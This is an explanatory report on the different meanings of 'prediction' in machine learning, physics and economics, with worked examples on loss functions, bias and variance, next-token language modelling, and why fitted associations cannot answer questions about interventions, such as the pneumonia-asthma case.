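# What "prediction" means in machine learning, physics and economics

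## What each field calls a prediction

In everyday English, a prediction is a statement about something that has not happened yet. Machine learning, physics and economics use the word in different technical senses, so a prediction in one field may not count as one in another. In machine learning, programmers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and they call nearly any output of such a program a prediction. Physicists usually mean a consequence of a theory. Economists often mean what will happen if someone changes a price, a tax or a law.

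Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained an image-recognition network on slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, on which pathologists had already marked the tumours. When the network receives a small patch of tissue and outputs "metastasis" (a cancer that has spread), people in machine learning say that it has predicted the disease, although the pathologists knew of the disease before anybody ran the network. In physics, by contrast, Albert Einstein calculated his prediction that the sun bends starlight from his general theory of relativity, and astronomers checked it at the eclipse of 1919. In economics, a prediction can be about a policy that may never be adopted, as when a finance ministry asks an economist what a higher tax on cigarettes would do to sales.

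This report uses the following terms. A *fitted prediction* is the output of a function chosen because it makes small errors on a body of data. A *derived prediction* is a consequence deduced from a theory and stated conditions, such as the mass of the sun. A *prediction of an effect* is a statement of what will happen if somebody deliberately changes something. A *forecast* is any statement about a future value, whatever the method. A statement about tomorrow's temperature is a forecast whether a meteorologist gets it from the equations of fluid motion or from a network fitted to old weather records.

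### Some terms, at an ice cream kiosk

The owner of an ice cream kiosk wants to know how many cones she will sell on a given day. The number of cones is the *outcome*, which machine learning papers also call the target or the label. She works it out from *features* such as the noon temperature and the day of the week. She fits a rule, perhaps forty cones plus ten for each degree above 15, to some of the days in last summer's ledger. These days are her *training data*. She keeps back other days as *test data* to see how far the rule misses, and its average miss on those days is its *held-out error*. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, recommends that no patient appear in both the training and the test data.

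Cone sales go up on days when the neighbours mow their lawns. That is an *association*, a statistical dependence of any kind between two quantities, and it is enough to make mowing a useful feature for predicting sales. An owner without a thermometer could count lawnmowers instead. Ice cream sales may also rise and fall with the number of murders, an example from Momin Malik's *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020). Hot weather affects both, so it is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two quantities move together although neither affects the other.

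To *intervene* on a quantity is to set it from outside instead of observing the value it takes by itself. A town council that shuts every kiosk intervenes on ice cream sales. Researchers who study causes write the probability of each number of murders after the council shuts the kiosks as P(murders | do(sales = 0)). Without the "do", P(murders | sales = 0) is the probability on days when nobody happened to buy ice cream, which are mostly cold days with few murders. Shutting the kiosks in a heatwave would not change the number of murders.

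### No direction in time

In statistics, a prediction need not be about the future. R, a programming language that statisticians use, has a function called "predict". According to R Documentation's *Predict method for Linear Model Fits*, a user who fits a straight line and calls the function without supplying new data gets back the line's values for the cases used in the fit. So if the kiosk owner fits her rule to June and asks for predictions, she gets thirty numbers for June, even though she already knows that month's takings. The same page also uses the word in a stricter sense. A "prediction interval", the margin of error around a single predicted value, always refers to future observations, and R issues a warning when a user requests one for the old data.

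In machine learning software, "prediction" has a slightly stricter meaning. The function *cross_val_predict* in scikit-learn, a Python library, divides the cases into groups and computes the predictions for each group with a model fitted to all the others. With a hundred days and five groups, five models are each fitted to eighty days and applied to the remaining twenty. All hundred days are in the past, but unlike the thirty numbers for June, each prediction comes from a model that was not fitted to the day it concerns.

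Clinical researchers define prediction to cover the present as well as the future. Collins and colleagues divide prediction models into diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now, and prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen to the patient later. At least 731 studies of diagnostic and prognostic models for covid-19 appeared in the first twelve months of the pandemic.

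Statisticians had loosened the word well before this. When they treat the quality of each of a hundred schools as a random draw from a wider population, they say they "predict" each school's quality, even though it is already set. They use "estimate" for quantities they regard as fixed. G. K. Robinson, a statistician who reviewed these methods in 1991, wrote that the convention "has somehow developed", seemingly without endorsing it. Jason Crawford's *"Prediction" and "explanation" are not causation* (2020) gives the extreme example of a statistician using data from 2020 to "predict" what happened in 1920, which is correct usage but would sound absurd to most people.

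*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines a predictor in the technical sense as a function that takes a description of a situation and an event, and returns a number. The event need not lie in the future, as long as the predictor has no access to the observation itself, through its inputs or otherwise. A network that receives new tissue without the pathologist's verdict meets this condition. The thirty numbers for June do not, at least on a strict reading, because the owner used June's sales to make the rule. Everyday usage in machine learning is looser. Pizzochero and Ratti point out that a model "predicts" even when its input is one of its own training examples.

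### Two complaints

Not everyone in the field accepts this usage. In *Limits to prediction*, notes for a course they taught at Princeton, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) reserve "true prediction" for future events and exclude image recognition. Their reason is that weather and human lives unfold forwards in time and noise accumulates along the way, so each further step is harder to foresee. Recognising a cat in a photograph means working backwards from the picture to the animal that produced it. Such inverse problems tend to be easier, although a tumour too small to show on a slide is also hard to recognise. Success with photographs is therefore poor evidence that anyone can foresee crimes or evictions, and calling both tasks prediction hides the difference in difficulty.

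Around 2010, several papers reported that messages on Twitter could predict how people would vote. In *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, the computer scientist Gayo-Avello (2012) reviewed these papers and put "It's not prediction at all!" first in his list of flaws. He found none that predicted a future result. They all argued, after the votes were in, that a prediction could have been made.

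Gayo-Avello's survey shows why this matters. The best-known paper in it, by Tumasjan and colleagues, found that in the German federal election of 2009, counting the tweets that mentioned each party came about as close to the vote as the polls did. Jungherr and colleagues replied that this depended on arbitrary choices. Tumasjan's team had counted only parties already in parliament, and the error changed with the dates chosen for counting. Other papers in the survey counted users instead of tweets, or tried to score the mood of each message, and some compared their results with polls, others with votes or seats. An analyst who already knows the election result can, without any dishonesty, settle on whichever combination agrees with it. Gayo-Avello had also tried similar methods on the American presidential election of 2008, and they showed Barack Obama winning every state, including Texas.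 He advised anybody with a method to predict the next election, since there are elections virtually all the time.

Malik extends the complaint to machine learning in general, arguing that until somebody shows that a model works in actual use, its predictions are only claims that a prediction could have been made. That seems too sweeping. The election papers are flawed because the analysts knew the outcome while they were still settling the method. Pizzochero and Ratti used their network as it stood after the last round of training and chose nothing by looking at the held-out slides, so those slides could show that the network was wrong much as a future patient's would. A national election has only one result, which everybody knows, so there is nothing to hold out. Malik does have a point about future use, since new slides may not look like the held-out ones.

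### Malik's definition and Rescher's ranking

For the rest of his paper, Malik uses "prediction" to mean the output of a model based on correlation, in the loose sense of any association. He asks readers to imagine scare quotes around the word wherever the subject is statistics or machine learning. In his account, the model extends old associations to new cases by assuming that the system has not changed. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same condition explicit. A statistical model describes how to predict some variables from others as long as experimental conditions do not change, but it does not predict what an intervention would do.

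Malik argues that in physics and economics, people take the word to involve causes. This is mostly true of economics. He cites Milton Friedman, who wrote of prediction in the presence of change, and the ministry's question about cigarettes is of this kind, though economists also publish plain forecasts of next year's growth. His claim fits physics less well. In *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, the historian Stephen Brush (2010) noticed that physicists write "predict" where other people would write "imply" or "entail". Physicists counted the slow drift in Mercury's orbit among the predictions of general relativity, though astronomers had known about the drift for decades. A physicist who wants to mark the difference can speak of predicting in advance, or of "retrodicting" a known fact. So derived predictions, like fitted ones, can concern the past, and they differ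 from fitted ones in being deduced.

Malik relates these senses to one another using a scale from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's *Predicting the Future* (1998), which is about prediction in the ordinary, forward-looking sense. The elementary methods are at the bottom. Trend projection assumes a trend will continue, so if sales have grown by a tenth every year, they will grow by a tenth next year. Curve fitting finds a formula that passes close to the observed points and uses it to estimate other values. Above these are the methods Rescher regards as scientific, which all need something that connects the evidence to the outcome. "Indicator coordination" relies on a causal correlation, such as the one between a falling barometer and a coming storm. Derivation from laws uses a deterministic or statistical law, as when an astronomer works out the date of an eclipse from the laws of motion.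 "Phenomenological modelling" relies on a formal mathematical or physical model of the process, such as a simulation of the atmosphere. Malik places machine learning among the elementary methods.

He adds that readers can accept or reject the value judgement, and there is a decent case for rejecting it, because the scale ranks methods by how much understanding goes into them rather than by how often they are right. Narayanan and Salganik think Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which wrongly put the earth at the centre, held astronomy back. But once astronomers had tuned its parameters to their observations, it gave remarkably accurate positions for the planets. Navigators relied on it for centuries, and its error didn't matter for their purpose.

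Each usage is legitimate in its own field. Pizzochero and Ratti doubt that machine learning models predict in the philosophers' sense, but they don't propose changing the field's vocabulary, because the models are predictors in the statistical sense of estimating an output from an input. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that science needs both causal explanation and the prediction of "new or future observations", and that confusing the two does harm. Explanation is a natural priority for people who advise on taxes, and by Shmueli's account economists use statistical models almost exclusively for causal explanation. She adds that some economists dispute whether prediction for its own sake is a proper aim of economics.

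The border between a fitted prediction and a prediction of an effect is partly a matter of naming. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2019), in *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right*, define prediction as using data to map some features of the world to others. They call predicting effects "counterfactual prediction", such as estimating the death rate a population would have had if everyone in it had been screened for bowel cancer. Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, instead classes the study of effects as a special case of prediction, because both generalise from cases with known outcomes to cases with unknown ones, though he grants that studying effects needs special tools. The choice of label probably matters little, as long as nobody mistakes an ordinary fitted prediction for an answer about an intervention.

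Some people treat a predicted probability as fate. Malik retells the case of an Argentine politician who praised a system that used public databases, saying it could tell from a girl's name and address, five or six years ahead, that she was "86% predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. If the figure was meaningful, about 86 of every hundred girls with that score would become pregnant in their teens provided nothing changed. A school or a clinic might change that considerably, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

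## How a fitted model produces a prediction

A fitted prediction comes from a procedure with four steps. The analyst chooses a family of candidate functions and a *loss*, which is a rule for scoring errors. She then finds the function in the family with the smallest average loss on the data, and applies it to a new case. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, writes x for the features, y for the outcome, F for the family and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss from predicting f(x) when the outcome is y. The fitting step picks the f in F that minimises

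(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n cases in the data.

Suppose the kiosk owner's ledger records sales of 58, 94 and 118 cones on days at 17, 20 and 23 degrees. Her model family is all straight lines, and her loss is the squared error. The line that starts at 40 cones at 15 degrees and adds ten for each degree above that gives 60, 90 and 120. It misses by 2, 4 and 2, so its average squared error is 8. Every other line has a higher average; for example, moving this one up by two cones raises the average to 12. For a new day at 25 degrees, the best-fitting line predicts 140 cones.

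According to Liang, machine learning and economic modelling differ mainly in the choice of F. Suppose an economist wants to predict the guaranteed amount of money a person would accept instead of a lottery ticket. In one classic model, a ticket with a 50% chance of $100 is worth (0.5 × 100^α)^(1/α) dollars to its owner. The economist uses the data only to choose α, which measures the person's attitude to risk. The ticket is worth $50 if α = 1 and $25 if α = 0.5.

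People in machine learning prefer model families that can fit almost any pattern. A *regression tree* sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average outcome of the training cases that had the same answers. A *random forest* averages many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. A *neural network* passes the features through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to that sum. Given enough units, even a network with one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs.

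With such a large family, the function that fits the training data best is more likely to have done so by luck. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares fitting to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are many poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's-eye by accident and take a good archer's place. Similarly, a tree with enough questions can put every training case on its own branch, which brings the training error to zero but gives terrible predictions for new cases. Analysts therefore limit the complexity of the function, which they call *regularisation*. For example, they might cap the number of questions in a tree, usually choosing the cap by trying several on data they kept out of the fit.

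### The conditional average

If the owner had unlimited data and could use any function at all, which one would have the smallest squared error? Take only the days at some temperature x, and let c be the number the function gives for them. Let m be the average sales on those days, which statisticians write as E[Y | X = x] and call the *conditional average*. Each day's error Y − c is the sum of Y − m and m − c, so the average squared error is

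E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = E[(Y − m)² | X = x] + 2(m − c) E[Y − m | X = x] + (m − c)²

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term does not contain c, so the owner cannot change it. Only (m − c)² depends on c, and it is smallest when c = m. The same argument works at every temperature, so the best possible function gives the conditional average at each one.

Suppose she sold 120, 130, 140 and 170 cones on four days at 25 degrees. Their average is 140, and predicting 140 gives an average squared error of 350. Predicting 130 gives 450, which is 350 plus the square of the ten-cone difference between 130 and the average. If her loss were the absolute error, her best prediction would be the median, which here is any number from 130 to 140. So the target depends partly on how the analyst scores errors.

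When the analyst codes a yes-or-no outcome as 1 or 0, the conditional average is the probability of a yes. For the network that Pizzochero and Ratti trained on lymph-node slides, it is the share of patches marked as tumour by pathologists, among all patches with the same pixels. If the pathologists always overlook a certain kind of tumour, a perfectly fitted network will overlook it too.

Liang points out that with enough observations at each value of x, a lookup table of averages comes close to the lowest achievable error. This works for some laboratory experiments, in which many people value the same lottery. It fails for houses described by 150 features because hardly any two are alike, so the analyst depends on the family of functions to interpolate between the observed cases.

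The conditional average depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y, which is how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Suppose the owner sells an average of 120 cones on days when the neighbours mow and 70 on days when they don't. The best function of mowing then predicts 120 cones on mowing days and 70 on other days, whether hot weather brings out both the mowers and the customers or the sight of people mowing makes passers-by want ice cream. A ban on mowing would reduce her sales only under the second explanation, but the joint distribution is the same under both, so no amount of fitting can tell us which is true.

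### Associations of any shape

People often describe fitted models as finding "correlations", which is right only if the word loosely means any statistical relationship. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Suppose an ice cream shop sells 60 cones at 15 degrees, 120 at 25, and 60 at 35, when people stay indoors. If the three temperatures are equally common, the correlation coefficient is zero, and the best-fitting straight line predicts 80 cones every day. A decision tree that splits at 20 and 30 degrees predicts the correct number every day.

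Associations can also involve many features at once. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, give the example of recognising faces in photographs, where a single pixel is nearly useless and only complicated combinations of pixels define a nose.

Since only a feature's association with the outcome counts, its causal role does not affect whether it belongs in the model. Lucking-Reiley and colleagues studied what determines the final price in 461 coin auctions on eBay. They left out the number of bidders, although it probably affects the price, because it results from the bidders' choices. Shmueli contrasts this with forecasting the price halfway through an auction, where the number of bidders so far should be included. A forecaster can't use a feature that isn't available when she makes the prediction. For example, the barrel helps explain a wine's quality, but it can't be used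 to predict the quality while the grapes are still on the vine. Even missing data can be a good feature, as when missing entries in a company's accounts help predict fraud.

### Predicting the next word

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, start from the same procedure. X is the text so far and Y is the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word. The family consists of all the versions of a very large neural network that different settings of its weights produce. The network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the usual loss is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next.

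Suppose that after the words "she bought an ice", the next word in the training text is "cream" 90% of the time and "lolly" 10% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average log loss of 0.33, using natural logarithms. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 0.69. An overconfident model that gives "cream" 99% has a loss of 0.47, because its loss is large whenever the next word is "lolly".

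The true frequencies always win. Let p be the true probability of each token and q the model's. The logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, so

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

Rearranging gives −Σ p ln q ≥ −Σ p ln p, and the two sides are equal only when q = p. The left side is the model's average loss, so the best possible model gives P(next token | text so far). This has the same form as the best prediction for tumours, but with many thousands of possible outcomes instead of two. To write a passage, the program draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

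"Next-word prediction" accurately describes this first stage of training. Developers then train the network further on other signals, such as people's ratings of its answers, which moves its probabilities away from the frequencies in the original text.

A method based on association can pick up complex patterns as well as simple ones. After "17 times 23 is", the next token in correct text is nearly always "391". A network can match that frequency by memorising the product or by doing the multiplication, and the log loss is the same either way.

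### Why a wrong model can predict better

The owner does not have unlimited data, so the function she ends up with depends on which days are in her ledger. Imagine many owners of identical kiosks, each with a different sample of days, who all fit a model and predict sales for the same new day. Shmueli takes from a standard textbook a formula that splits their expected squared error into three parts:

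expected error = noise + bias² + variance

The *noise* is how much sales vary around their true conditional average, and it remains even for an owner who knows that average exactly. The *bias* is the gap between the true average and the owners' average prediction. The *variance* is how widely the owners' predictions scatter around that average prediction. The derivation is like the one for the conditional average. The error is written as a sum of three pieces, and their cross terms average to zero. A richer family usually has less bias and more variance.

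An analyst who wants to explain sales mainly tries to remove bias, so that her model matches the real process, while one who wants to predict sales only needs the total error to be small. In an appendix, Shmueli shows that these aims can conflict even when the analyst knows the correct form of the model.

The numbers in this example are invented. The owner knows her sales on an average day. In truth, each degree above the average temperature adds 10 cones, each hour of sunshine above the average adds 2, and sales also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 cones. She has data from four days, which were −2, −1, 1 and 2 degrees from the average temperature and −1, −2, 2 and 1 hours from the average sunshine. She can fit the true model, with both features, or a wrong one that leaves out sunshine. The table gives the expected squared error for new days with the same weather as these four.

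| Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and sunshine (true) | 25 | 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Temperature only (wrong) | 25 | 3.6 | 6.25 | 34.85 |

The model without sunshine is wrong but predicts better. Leaving out sunshine adds 3.6 in bias, but it halves the variance because it leaves only one number to estimate, instead of two, from the four noisy days.

The general condition that Shmueli reports, from Wu, Harris and McAuley, is that leaving out q features lowers the expected error when

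qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

The left side is the noise variance multiplied by the number of omitted features. The right side is the part of the omitted features' contribution that the remaining features cannot reproduce, squared and summed over the days in the data. In the example, the left side is 25 and the right side is 14.4. The wrong model therefore tends to predict better when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are weak, the features are highly correlated with one another, or the sample is small.

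The wrong model's advantage disappears with more data. If the owner had forty days with the same pattern of weather, the right side would be 144. The true model's expected error would fall to 26.25, and the wrong model's only to about 29.2, because more days reduce the variance but leave the bias at 3.6.

The wrong model also overestimates the effect of temperature, giving 11.6 cones per degree on average instead of 10. Warm days tend to be sunny, so when the model leaves out sunshine, the coefficient on temperature absorbs part of its effect. An owner with four days of data should use this model to decide how many cones to prepare, but not to estimate how much a degree of warmth adds to sales. Better predictions therefore do not show that a model is closer to the truth, a point that Shmueli credits to Hagerty and Srinivasan. Del Giudice (2024) calls it the "Prediction-Explanation Fallacy"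 when researchers explain something with models optimised for prediction and ignore the trade-off between the two goals. He thinks the fallacy has become ubiquitous in scientific uses of machine learning.

### Ten models of the same houses

The economists Mullainathan and Spiess fitted several kinds of model to data on 10,000 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey. The models predicted the logarithm of each home's value from 150 variables, such as the number of rooms and the region. They then tested the models on 41,808 other homes, using R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. An ordinary linear regression had an R² of 47.3% on the training homes and 41.7% on the new ones. A random forest had an R² of 85.1% on the training homes but only 45.5% on the new ones. Much of its accuracy on the training homes was therefore due to overfitting,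 though it still predicted the new homes better than the regression did.

They also used LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients, so that many of them become exactly zero. Its R² on the new homes was 43.3%. The fitted LASSO did not use the number of dining rooms, but this doesn't show that dining rooms matter little for the price of a house.

To see whether such a conclusion would hold up, Mullainathan and Spiess randomly divided the homes into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a LASSO to each. They kept the penalty the same so that any differences would come from the data and not from the tuning. Each model left out more than half the variables. Few variables were consistently kept or left out across the groups, yet R² stayed roughly constant.

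This happens because the variables overlap. Houses with more rooms also have more floor area, so a model can predict the price about equally well from either, and small chance differences in the sample determine which one it uses. In an ordinary regression, this overlap would produce large standard errors, a sign that the individual coefficients are unreliable. A LASSO doesn't provide this sign by default, and standard errors that allow for the selection of variables are hard to construct.

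Overlap between inputs can even change the sign of a coefficient. In an example from the textbook chapter *Extending the Least Squares Algorithm*, a regression that predicts house prices has a negative coefficient for bedrooms when it includes living area. Without living area, each extra bedroom adds 13,935 to the predicted price. Both calculations are correct. When the model includes living area, the bedroom coefficient applies to houses of the same size, where an extra bedroom leaves less space for everything else.

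Mullainathan and Spiess distinguish two kinds of estimate using symbols from econometrics. ŷ is an estimated outcome, such as the value of a particular house, and β̂ is an estimated coefficient, such as the contribution of a dining room. They argue that machine learning belongs with the tools for estimating ŷ. An analyst can check a predicted value against the actual one, so she can search a huge family of functions and still know whether the result is any good. She can't check a coefficient against the true β, so she has to rely on assumptions about how the data came about. For example, LASSO reliably picks out the right variables only if none of the irrelevant ones is even moderately related to the relevant ones, which Mullainathan and Spiess think is unrealistic for houses.

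Many questions in economics are about a model's parameters (β), but some are only about its predictions (ŷ). Jean and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate local economic conditions in five African countries from satellite images. An aid agency can use the estimates to find poor districts without knowing which pixels contributed to them.

### Breiman's case for accuracy

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described nature as a black box that turns inputs x into outputs y. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a particular mechanism inside the box, such as a linear equation with random noise, and used the data to estimate its parameters. He belonged to the other 2%, who treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for any function that predicted y from x.

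He complained that the majority treated conclusions about their model's mechanism as conclusions about nature's mechanism. For example, one well-known statistician looked for sex discrimination in a university's staff salaries by fitting a linear regression with gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient on gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although the study had focused on the model and not on whether it suited the problem.

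Breiman thought the tests statisticians use to check whether a model fits were too weak. In a simulation with seven features, he found that the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely non-linear. So two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, find that both pass, and reach different conclusions about the mechanism. Since the tests only give a pass or a fail, they can't be used to choose between the two models.

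Breiman's alternative is to give a model the inputs from a real case and check how close its output is to what actually happened. He formed this view during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he detected chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. He trained on 25,000 compounds and tested on 5,000. A decision tree built from 1,500 possible yes-or-no questions was right 95% of the time, for compounds with and without chlorine. In another project, he used regressions on more than 450 weather variables to forecast the next day's ozone in Los Angeles. These forecasts failed the same test because they gave too many false alarms.

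This standard for prediction is hard to fault, and it doesn't require anybody to give up explicit models of the data. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* agrees with Breiman about the value of open-ended predictive methods but objects that he misunderstood Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian can treat a model as a regularised way of making predictions without assuming that it is true.

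But Breiman also thought that algorithmic models could give more reliable information about how inputs relate to outputs, and this part of his case is weaker. He called having many equally good models the "Rashomon" effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, identifies it as one of his key arguments against assuming a mechanism, because the analyst cannot tell which model generated the data. The effect is just as much of a problem for someone who ranks models by accuracy, since the ten LASSO models were about equally accurate and the true model came second in the four-day example. Rudin belongs to neither of Breiman's camps and argues that causality, simplicity and accuracy are all attainable without the limitations that worried him.

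Large neural networks have the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many distinct models with the same held-out performance, even when the data and the specification stay fixed. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) describes image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random choices in training. Their scores were practically the same on the standard test photographs but varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of deliberately corrupted photographs.

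Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*, asked when an analyst can use predictive accuracy to choose the model that explains best. They simulated 28,800 data sets, each with a known true effect of a treatment on an outcome, and fitted 1,728,000 models. Choosing by accuracy was safe only among models sufficiently consistent with the true causal structure. A typical problem is a variable that both the treatment and the outcome affect. If a drug and the patient's recovery both change how often the patient visits the clinic, including the number of visits can help to predict recovery but distorts the estimated effect of the drug. The simulations cover one causal diagram and a fairly simple class of models, so the exact conditions for safe use may differ in other settings. Still, an analyst needs some knowledge of the causes, from a source other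 than accuracy, before she can treat accuracy as a sign of a good explanation.

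## Why a good fit does not say what an intervention will do

Suppose a survey records how much each person exercises, X, and how cheerful each person is, Y. A researcher rescales both scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, and finds a correlation of 0.8 between them. She wants to know whether a programme that gets people to exercise more would cheer them up. With these invented numbers, at least three mechanisms could have produced her data:

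- In the *exercise world*, exercise improves mood: Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36.
- In the *mood world*, cheerfulness makes people exercise: X = 0.8Y + noise, again with variance 0.36.
- In the *health world*, exercise and mood have no effect on each other, but good health raises both. If H is a person's health, also with mean 0 and variance 1, then X = √0.8 H + noise and Y = √0.8 H + noise, and each noise has variance 0.2.

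All these quantities follow normal distributions (bell curves), and the noise terms are independent of one another and of the causes.

If the researcher predicts mood as b times exercise, her average squared error is

E[(Y − bX)²] = 1 − 1.6b + b²

The mean squared error is smallest at b = 0.8, where it equals 0.36. Because the scores are normal, no curve does better than this line, so an ideal fit would find the conditional average, 0.8x. Guessing the mean for everybody gives an error of 1, so R² is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. These results are the same whichever world she lives in.

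Now she runs the programme. A lottery assigns each person an amount of exercise, again with mean 0 and variance 1, and everyone complies. In the exercise world, mood still equals 0.8X plus the same noise, so her model does as well as before. In the mood world and the health world, X is now independent of Y, so the average squared error of her model is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 and its R² is 1 − 1.64 = −0.64. A negative R² means that she would predict better by ignoring exercise and guessing the mean.

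| World | R² in the survey | R² after the lottery | Average mood of people observed at X = 2 | Average mood of people assigned X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise world | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mood world | 0.64 | −0.64 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Health world | 0.64 | −0.64 | 1.6 | 0 |

### Seeing and doing

The last two columns of the table are averages of two different distributions. The first is P(Y | X = x), for people who happen to exercise x. The second is P(Y | do(X = x)), for people whose exercise somebody sets to x without intervening on anything else. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) defines X as a cause of Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) differs for at least two values of x, so exercise causes mood only in the exercise world.

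All three kinds of world produce real associations. The protein D-dimer appears in the blood only once clotting has begun, so doctors can use it to predict clots in cancer patients, as Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reflection on modern methods*. But the clot produces the protein, so a drug that cleared D-dimer from the blood would not remove the clot. Countries with more breeding storks have more human births, and Mooij and colleagues suggest land area as the hidden cause. Data collection is a fourth source of association. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find that those with a good battery often have a broken starter motor, though neither part affects the other.

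In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) arranges questions in three levels. The lowest level is association, such as how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss. The second is intervention, such as what would happen if a shop doubled a product's price. The highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened to a particular person, such as whether aspirin stopped her headache. He argues that we cannot answer a question at one level using only information from a lower one.

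### More rows of the same data

A normal distribution of two quantities depends only on their means, their variances and their correlation. These are the same in all three worlds, so any given data set is as probable in one world as in another. If the researcher starts out thinking the three worlds equally likely, she should still think so after a million rows. Held-out data from the same survey do not help, since R² is 0.64 there in every world, and a different loss function does not help either. Pearl says that interventional quantities cannot be inferred from passive observation "regardless of how big the data".

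The same problem arises with distributions other than bell curves. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) argues that any joint distribution of X and Y can be written as P(X)P(Y | X), as though X came first, or as P(Y)P(X | Y), as though Y did, and that a suitably chosen hidden cause of both can also reproduce it. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a more general theorem about *structural causal models*, which are sets of equations giving each quantity as a function of its causes. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, for almost all such models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions.

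A neural network with the structure of a causal model can match the observational data perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that such a network exists for almost any true mechanism. According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), the observed and interventional distributions can differ by any amount, even when the intervention is tiny.

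Measuring more variables can help even when surveying more people cannot. If the survey had measured health, the researcher could see that, in the health world, exercise and mood are unrelated among equally healthy people. Assumptions about the shape of the relationship can help too. Suppose she assumes that the effect Y is a function of the cause X plus noise that is independent of X. If the function is curved, this description usually fits in only one direction, because the scatter of Y around its curve is the same at every x, while the scatter of X around its curve changes with y. Mooij and colleagues tested methods of this kind on 100 pairs with a known direction, such as altitude and temperature. One of the best methods was right for 63% of the pairs, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. That is some evidence of direction, but hardly enough to base a policy on.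 They also assumed that there was no hidden common cause, which rules out the health world.

Pearl also wrote in 2018 that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions that were new to it, such as a ban on cigarettes. Current chatbots do answer such questions, but this does not refute his argument about data, because their training text contains much more than passive observations. It includes reports of clinical trials and smoking bans, and people's explanations of what causes what.

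### Asthma and pneumonia

In the best-known medical case of this mistake, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to save money by identifying as many pneumonia patients as possible who could safely be treated at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. They fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of these patients, using symptoms, test results and medical history, and tested the models on the other 4,352. The models did well. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

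*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one method produced readable rules. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for somebody with pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient.

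No score on the test patients could have exposed the problem, because asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care. A model that used the rule would, if anything, have scored better than one that ignored it. The doctors needed the risk of death for a patient with given symptoms under do(treated at home), but the models estimated the risk for patients whom hospitals had admitted and treated as they saw fit. Nobody in the database, with or without asthma, had been treated at home. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) identify the false assumption that a patient with a low risk of death in hospital would also have had a low risk at home.

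The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one of its data sets, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The team still decided against using the networks on patients. It could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthmatics, but nobody could read the networks to see what else was wrong. Perhaps pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, in which case the network would have given them a low risk and they would have been sent home.

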